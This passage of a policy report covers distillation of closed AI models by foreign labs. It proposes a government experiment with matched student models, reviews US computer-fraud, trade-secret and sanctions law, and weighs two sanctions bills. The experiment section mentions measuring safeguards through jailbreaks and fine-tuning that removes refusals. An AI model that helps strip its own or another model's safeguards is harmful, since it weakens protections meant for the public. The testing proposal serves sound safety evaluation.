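| B | A leading closed model, with the developer's permission |
| C | The best available open-weight model |

The gap between B and A is the total gain from distilling the closed model, and the gap between B and C is the part of that gain that the distiller couldn't have got from a model anyone can download. Suppose A solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks, B solves 55% and C solves 52%. Distilling the closed model has then raised the score by 15 percentage points, but denying the distiller access to it would have prevented only 3 of them.

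The comparison with student C could also be misleading. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and their makers may have distilled Claude to build them. CNAS warns that other developers can then distil those models. If B barely beat C because C's teacher had itself been distilled from Claude, closing accounts today would achieve little, even though closing them a year earlier might have achieved a lot. CAISI could add a fourth student whose teacher is an open-weight model with a better-known history, such as gpt-oss. The base model also has to be free of the closed teacher's outputs for student A to be a valid comparison.

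CAISI would then give every student the same tests:

- Ordinary coding and agentic work, which the campaigns mostly targeted.
- Dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity. If the training prompts contained nothing about either subject, this would also check Anthropic's finding that harmless exchanges can increase such abilities.
- Safeguards. Testers would count refusals of harmful requests, first in plain form, then with a jailbreak, and finally after a little extra training meant to remove the refusals.

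More student models could be trained on the closed model's grades alone, or on its reasoning summaries, which would answer Sokhansanj's question about access. All the students should also go through reinforcement learning before the tests, because Javaheri and colleagues found that it can largely erase early differences between students.

The number of exchanges should vary too. CNAS cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. It also cites Epoch AI's estimate that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for the supervised fine-tuning of R1. At Lambert's rates, that is only about 260,000 to 680,000 exchanges. CAISI could therefore learn much from student models trained on 100,000, 1 million and 10 million exchanges.

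CNAS is pessimistic about a full version of this experiment. The researchers would need a Chinese company's base model and private training data, and would have to pay for training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

A smaller version would be far cheaper. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a student with 8 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens needs

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 10^{10} \approx 5 \times 10^{20} \text{ operations}$$

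which might cost a thousand dollars or two in rented computing power. The teacher's answers would cost much more, about $250,000 at $25 per million tokens, unless the developer donated them. Reinforcement learning and careful testing would add to the bill, but this is within reach of a government office.

Because small students may not behave like large ones, CAISI could test students of three sizes and see whether the advantage from the closed teacher grows or shrinks with size. It would also need many test tasks. With 500 tasks and scores near 50%, the difference between two students has a random error of about 3 points, as large as the gap between B and C in the example. Reducing the error to 1 point would take about 5,000 tasks.

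Anthropic could make the experiment more realistic by giving CAISI the exchanges it recorded in an actual campaign, which would let CAISI train on the data a distiller collected. But the recordings of Moonshot's relayed traffic include private material from Kimi's customers, so Anthropic would first have to remove that material or choose a campaign without such traffic.

A large gap in dangerous abilities between B and C would justify spending much more on government help against distillation. Because Commerce has an interest in the result, CAISI should publish its plan before it starts and let outside researchers check the results. It should not release any student model with dangerous new abilities.

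### Customers' data in government hands

Reporting campaigns to intelligence agencies could also expose private data. The requests that DeepSeek and Moonshot relayed probably included some from Americans, so a developer that sent the NSA a complete record of such a campaign could be handing over those users' conversations.

If the Stored Communications Act covers AI services, it restricts providers from disclosing customers' messages and records, with an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property. CNAS considers it unsettled how the Act applies to sharing across the industry, and asks for guidance that would allow companies to exchange account indicators, network addresses and hashed prompts. Under the Act, a provider can generally give another company account records that contain no messages, but it needs an exception to give the same records to a government agency. CISA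 2015 would allow that disclosure if the records count as threat indicators.

The safest approach is for AI companies to send the government as little data as possible. A list of card fingerprints and server addresses is enough for the NSA to start looking for a reseller, and if investigators need to read the prompts, they can ask a judge for a warrant. The confidential channel in H.R. 8283 should have similar limits. IAPS criticises the bill for not addressing privacy, but its own proposal to let the reports circulate within government would make these limits more important, because more officials would see each report.

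Even in a voluntary system, a developer that wants a defence contract, or that regulators are investigating, may not feel free to refuse when officials ask for customers' records. Congress could require the agencies to publish how many reports they receive and how often these include the text of conversations.

### Who gets the warnings

Government help could favour companies that are already close to government. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called the April memo the first major US response to complaints from Silicon Valley companies. The large developers have staff in Washington and regular contact with the agencies. CNAS's proposal for security clearances would also give their employees access to information that start-up employees couldn't see.

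The practical reasons to start with these companies are that distillers use their models most and the NSA can't brief hundreds of small firms in person. But distillers could move to the companies left out, as they could when warnings are shared only within the Frontier Model Forum.

The September advisory was the fairest kind of help, since everyone could read it, but also one of the least specific. The agencies could offer more specific help and still be fair by sending an unclassified list of addresses to any American company that sells access to models and has passed a basic ownership check. Each extra copy costs almost nothing but makes the list more likely to reach a distiller. The NSA could give the most sensitive warnings only to the companies whose services the distiller was using, whatever their size.

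### Help from other governments

The three agencies called for sharing with allied nations but issued the September advisory without any foreign partner. Allies do publish joint warnings on other subjects. On the day Kratsios signed his memo, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from several countries released an advisory on Chinese hackers' use of hijacked home routers, Uren reports.

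Britain has contributed most visibly through testing. Its AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 and found that their ability to carry out cyberattacks without human help was improving rapidly, according to IAPS. IAPS also cites British government assessments that the abilities of frontier models were doubling every four months and that the leading Chinese open-weight models were about eight months behind. Like CAISI's assessments, these compare finished models, which limits their value as evidence about distillation. The institute could be more useful by running its own version of the experiment with matched student models, which would also test whether CAISI's result can be replicated outside the Commerce Department.

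Singapore's help may matter more than Britain's for finding resellers. Many of Moonshot's accounts appeared to be there, as did many of the relay programs CNAS found. According to Just Security, the State Department told its diplomats on April 24 to warn other governments about the campaigns. CNAS suggests offering those governments technical help to find the networks themselves. The NSA might have to spy to learn who rents a relay server in Singapore, but authorities there could probably find out by asking the company that hosts it.

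## Legal action against deceptive access, and the broader rules it could replace

Government intelligence about a campaign can also help a developer sue or a prosecutor bring charges. American law already forbids much of what distillers do to get access, such as using stolen payment cards and other people's identities. It doesn't clearly forbid training a model on another model's answers, and some members of Congress want to change that.

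### Computer fraud after *Van Buren*

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. It applies to anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by going beyond the access they have. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and victims can sue.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court ruled in his favour by six votes to three, holding that users exceed their authorised access when they obtain information from areas of the computer that are off-limits to them, according to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*. Van Buren had access to the database, so he did not violate the Act by using it for an improper purpose.

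By the same reasoning, a company that trains a rival model on answers it was allowed to receive has generally not committed computer fraud, even if the developer's terms forbid the training. In August 2025 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that, without "evidence of code-based hacking", employees who broke their employer's computer policies had not violated the Act, according to the law firm Sidley's *Van Buren in Action* (2025). But the Supreme Court left open whether a contract can put information off-limits or whether only a technical barrier can, though it suggested that a login check could, as Lawfare noted.

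The case that helps developers most involved such a check. Guy Cuomo helped run a business that found out where debtors worked. Its employees started applications for unemployment benefits in the debtors' names, because the state's computer then displayed the applicant's latest employer. In January 2025 a federal appeals court in New York upheld his convictions for computer fraud. Judge Kearse (2025), in *USA v. Cuomo*, explained that anybody could open an account on the state's website with a name and an email address, but that seeing work records required a valid social security number and an address. Cuomo passed this second check with other people's details. He received 45 months in prison, 24 of them for identity theft.

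### False names, proxies and returning after a ban

A distiller who signs up with an invented name and a working email address has done little more than Cuomo did at the first step, which was open to everyone. A distiller who passes an identity check with somebody else's passport is in much the same position as Cuomo at the second step. Using forged papers for a start-up that doesn't exist falls somewhere in between. The distiller could argue that Cuomo obtained private records, whereas Anthropic sells Claude's answers to the public, but the Act refers simply to "information".

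Courts have good reason to require a real identity check before they treat a false name as a crime. Without that requirement, a developer could make any customer criminally liable by adding a line to its sign-up form. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in a court brief that Congress did not mean to let website owners "create criminal liability on their own terms" (EFF 2025), though its argument was about people using valid credentials.

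Using a proxy is legal in itself, and many honest customers do it for privacy. A block on Chinese network addresses is a technical barrier, but a court might not treat it like a login because it shuts out a whole country regardless of anyone's credentials. After state governments blocked the network address of Cuomo's office, employees used a service that hid their address. Kearse described this as part of the deception, but the convictions were based on the identity check.

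A block aimed at one company is stronger evidence. Facebook told the start-up Power Ventures to stop collecting data from its site and blocked its network address. Power switched to other addresses, and in 2016 an appeals court in California found that it had violated the Act by continuing. According to the law firm Proskauer, the court also held that breaking terms of use does not by itself violate the Act.

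Returning after a ban fits the Act best, because the developer has withdrawn its permission. Judge Ambro (2025) set out this rule in *United States of America v. Frances M. Eddings*. A woman who had stopped working at a charity kept reading a board member's email through a link that still worked. The court overturned her accomplice's conviction because the charity had done nothing to withdraw its permission. Ambro contrasted this with an earlier case in which former employees used a colleague's password after the company had cancelled their own, and courts upheld the convictions.

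The person must also know that the permission has ended. Developers send ban notices to whoever holds the account, which may be an invented customer or a reseller, so Alibaba's engineers could claim they never saw one. Moving the traffic to another pool of accounts soon after a ban suggests they knew. A developer could remove the doubt by writing to Alibaba's lawyers to withdraw permission from the company, its subsidiaries and anyone acting for them.

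This rule could also apply to honest customers. If a developer wrongly bans a small firm and the firm opens a second account to keep its product running, the firm has also ignored a withdrawal of permission. Prosecutors probably wouldn't pursue such a case, but the developer could still threaten to sue.

### Contract and fraud claims

A developer whose terms forbid training competing models can easily allege breach of contract, but winning useful damages would be harder. The customer named on the contract may not exist, and the distiller has paid for at least some of the answers. The developer's main loss would be customers who moved to the rival model, and nobody knows how much of that model's success came from distillation.

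The developer could set a price in advance. Under the terms of the social media company X, anyone who collects more than a million posts in a day owes $15,000 per million. At that rate, the 151 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would cost less than $2.3 million, which would hardly deter a company of Alibaba's size. But courts refuse to enforce a much higher price if it looks like a penalty rather than an estimate of the harm.

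Copyright law may limit contract claims as well. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, which collects and sells web data, partly because X was trying to control the copying of posts it didn't own. AI developers face a similar problem, since they generally have no copyright in their models' answers.

Wire fraud is a broader criminal charge that covers schemes to get money or property by lying about something important over the internet or by phone. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a contractor who had lied to win public painting work, even though the customer got the painting it paid for. A distiller that pays full price but lies about its identity might therefore be guilty too. Prosecutors would still have to convince a court that access to a model, or the model's answers, counts as property.

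Card fraud is simpler to prove. Federal law forbids using stolen card numbers or account codes to get $1,000 or more in value within a year, and this probably covers stolen API keys. A prosecutor wouldn't need to mention distillation, and the charge would apply to a reseller regardless of who its customers were.

The table gives a rough judgement of the claims. No court appears to have applied the CFAA to distillation.

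| What the distiller does | Computer fraud claim | Other likely claims |
|---|---|---|
| Uses its real name and trains a rival model | Weak | Breach of contract |
| Signs up with an invented name | Fairly weak | Breach of contract, perhaps wire fraud |
| Passes an identity check with another person's documents | Strong | Identity theft, wire fraud |
| Uses a proxy to get around a regional block | Uncertain | Breach of contract, perhaps wire fraud |
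| Returns after a ban it knows about | Strong | Breach of contract, perhaps wire fraud |
| Uses a stolen API key | Strong | Fraud with a stolen account code |
| Pays with a stolen card | Uncertain | Card fraud, wire fraud |

### Defendants abroad

These claims achieve little unless a court can reach the defendant or its property. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and Chinese courts rarely enforce American judgments. In January 2026 Linwei Ding, the Google employee who copied files about AI chips, became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act, according to Toner. But he lived in California, within reach of American courts, and he stole documents rather than distilling a model. It is unconfirmed whether any developer or prosecutor brought a case over distillation itself in 2026.

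Alibaba has far more to lose from an American judgment than DeepSeek, because Alibaba's shares trade in New York and it rents out computers in American data centres.

Suing the intermediaries may work better. In December 2024 Microsoft sued an international group that had used stolen API keys to sell access to Microsoft's AI services. A federal court in Virginia let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and the company later named suspects in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The group's customers used the services to make harmful images rather than to distil models, but an AI developer could try the same approach against a reseller's website. Seizing the site would disrupt the reseller without requiring extradition, although the reseller could set up a new one.

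### Copyright, patents and trade secrets

Intellectual property law is less useful to developers. Sokhansanj rules out copyright because an AI system can't be an author, and because a distiller never sees the parts of a model that copyright might protect, such as its software. Patents protect inventions such as training methods, but collecting a model's answers doesn't copy the developer's method. He notes that the leading developers have not claimed that distillation infringes their patents.

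Trade secret law comes closest to covering distillation attacks. It prohibits using improper means to obtain valuable information that the owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. Misrepresentation counts as improper means, but reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it, does not. Developers would have difficulty claiming that their models' answers are secret, because they sell them to anyone who opens an account.

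*Compulife v. Newman* (2020) gives them a possible reply. Compulife kept a secret database of life insurance prices but let the public look up individual quotes for free. A hacker working for its competitors used a program to request more than 43 million quotes, covering every combination of customer details in two postcodes. A federal appeals court held that the database could still be secret even though each quote was public, so taking enough of the quotes could be an unlawful way of taking the database.

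A developer could argue that distillers do something similar. An ordinary customer learns little about how Claude solves problems from a few thousand answers, but a company that collects millions, chosen to cover a whole skill such as coding, gets a usable copy of that skill, which Anthropic developed through a great deal of secret work. If the company used false names, it got the answers by misrepresentation, and Anthropic tried to stop it by checking identities and closing accounts. Toner mentions a narrower version, that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data might count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means.

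Sokhansanj thinks a trade secret claim over a model's ordinary answers is very unlikely to succeed, and he is probably right. Each insurance quote came from an existing database, so the hacker obtained part of that database. Claude, by contrast, composes its answers on request, and no number of them reproduces its weights or reveals how Anthropic trained it.

Anthropic would have a much better claim over the hidden reasoning it says Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered, because it does keep that secret.

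### Treating distillation as theft

Congress could settle the question by defining distillation as trade secret theft. The Economic Espionage Act already allows up to 10 years in prison for stealing trade secrets for commercial gain, and up to 15 years when the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government. Under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, the President must sanction foreign people and companies that commit significant trade secret theft if the theft seriously threatens national security or the economy. IAPS recommends considering sanctions on distillers under this law.

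Trade secret law is also attractive because it can apply to conduct abroad. In 2024 an appeals court let Motorola recover damages for a Chinese radio maker's sales outside the United States, because the Chinese company had promoted the products at American trade shows.

Sokhansanj fears that a definition of trade secrets aimed at foreign spies would spread to private lawsuits. This could happen immediately, because the Economic Espionage Act and the federal law on private trade secret suits share a definition. If Congress changed it to cover a model's answers, OpenAI could sue an American start-up for training on GPT's answers. Congress could limit the change to foreign companies, but it could instead sanction those companies for fraud without calling distillation theft.

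### Sanctions and trade blacklisting

Two bills would punish foreign distillers without creating a property right. The first is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283. The second, the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act, takes most of its wording from the House bill but has stricter penalties. This comparison uses both bills as introduced.

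| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Can a breach of terms alone count as an attack? | Yes, if the terms forbid training on outputs | Yes, if the terms forbid training on outputs |
| Public list of attackers | Yes | Yes |
| Adding them to the Entity List | A committee of officials decides | Required |
| Freezing their assets | The President may | The President must |
| Presidential waiver | None | Yes, for both penalties |
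| Progress | Committee approved it 43–0 in April | Introduced on August 5 |

The Entity List is a trade blacklist. Exporters need a licence to send a listed company goods or technology covered by American export rules, and officials may refuse licences by default. *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2026) describes the Senate bill as authorising these penalties, but the bill's text makes them mandatory unless the President waives them.

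FDD Action (2026) says the House bill would close a loophole that lets China get around controls on AI chips by distilling American models "instead of training its own". That overstates what distillation can do, since the student model also needs chips to train on. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost about $35 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money.

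Bill Huizenga, the House bill's sponsor, also offered it in June as an amendment to the defence bill, and the House Rules Committee published the text. On November 15, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass the House bill. Like the antitrust bill, both sanctions bills expire in early January unless Congress passes them first.

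The Commerce Department doesn't have to wait for either bill, because existing law lets it list foreign companies that threaten national security. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the department had not listed any over distillation by mid-October. In November it listed the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others, but the reason was the risk that they would divert advanced chips, according to the rule quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

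The bills' main flaw is that they define an attack too broadly. They cover any foreign company that conducts one, whatever its country. A Paris start-up that opened an account in its own name and trained a small model on GPT's answers, against OpenAI's terms, could therefore end up on the same list as a laboratory that used thousands of fraudulent accounts. An American company that did what the start-up did would not be listed, because the bills apply only to foreign companies.

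OpenAI could also change who was at risk of sanctions by changing its terms. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the House bill but would require both intentional account fraud and systematic extraction. She also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each name on the list and to explicitly protect academic research, security testing and open-source development. These changes would fix most of the problem. Without them, mistakes would be hard to challenge because neither bill sets a standard of proof for the list.

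### Restricting the models themselves

Congress could also restrict the sale or use of models trained on distilled data. Officials would first have to prove which models were trained this way, and hidden marks in a model's answers can provide only some of the evidence. They would then have to find copies of those models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the select committee on China, says a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products".

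Much of the cost would fall on businesses that hadn't deceived anyone. An American company might have built its customer service on a Chinese model two years before anyone proved where the training data came from. It would then have to replace the model and test everything again. The Chinese developer would lose a user that may never have paid it.

The House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, The Record reported in November. Such a rule depends on who made the model, so officials can apply it without proving distillation. But it gives Chinese developers no reason to stop distilling, because their models would stay banned even if they stopped.

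### What broad rights would cost

Sokhansanj would rather punish deceptive access than give developers new rights in outputs. The strongest support for his position is that model outputs are so widely shared and reused. Researchers share collections of chatbot conversations, other researchers train open models on them, and thousands of people adapt those models. If OpenAI owned the right to train on its models' answers, all these people might need its permission, even though most had never opened an OpenAI account. Training on the WildChat conversations that Khilar used to test detectors would become risky.

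A large developer could manage this by using its own models' outputs. If it had distilled a competitor's model, the two could settle by licensing each other. A university or a three-person start-up has nothing to trade and may not be able to afford a lawyer. It might stop using any data that could contain AI-written text, which would rule out much of the recent web.

Sokhansanj's complaint that developers want to stop others from learning as they did also has some merit. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, Johnson (2026) called questions about who owns the data in AI systems "fraught".

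Developers can reply that they publish nothing when they sell an answer, and that a customer who agrees not to train on it should keep the agreement. That is a good argument for enforcing contracts, but not for a right against people who never agreed to one. Developers can also argue that companies will spend less on new models if rivals can copy them cheaply. This may become a serious problem, but developers have kept investing heavily despite the distillation campaigns.

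### Whether narrow tools can deter foreign companies

The best objection to Sokhansanj's approach is that a Chinese laboratory may not care about breaking American computer fraud law. Suppose distillation saves a laboratory $50 million but risks a $200 million judgment, which it has a 5% chance of having to pay. The expected penalty is only $10 million, so the laboratory has no financial reason to stop.

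A broader right would have the same weakness, because developers would enforce it in the same courts. If a developer can't collect a California fraud judgment from DeepSeek, calling the offence theft of outputs won't help. A broader right would reliably deter only people within reach of American courts, and they mostly aren't the ones running fraudulent accounts.

Sanctions reach further because they affect things the United States controls, such as chips, dollar payments and access to American customers. Just Security therefore recommends escalating in stages, with Entity List additions and a new sanctions order. But Congress could attach these penalties to a narrow offence covering only account fraud and ban evasion. Such a bill would punish Moonshot or Alibaba as severely as H.R. 8283 would, without threatening the start-up in Paris. Sokhansanj accepts that sanctions may be useful, but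 thinks they may work better as punishment or foreign policy than as a way to stop distillation.

He may be right about their limited effect. Zhipu was already on the Entity List when it released what government testers called the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. A listing restricts what exporters can send a company but doesn't stop people from downloading its models. Listed companies can also work through subsidiaries. A rule extending the list to many of these subsidiaries is suspended until January 10, 2027, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

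Losing access to computing power seems to hurt more. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But general chip controls apply to Chinese companies whether or not they distil American models, so they are a poor way to discourage distillation. A penalty for fraud gives a company a reason to stop only if stopping can get the penalty eased or lifted, and neither bill includes a way for a company that stopped to get its assets released.

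A banned account stops working wherever its owner lives, so closing accounts doesn't depend on deterrence. Lawsuits are most useful as support for account closures, especially against resellers whose websites, servers or bank accounts a court can reach. They make replacement accounts more expensive, even if nobody from the laboratory doing the distilling ever appears in court.
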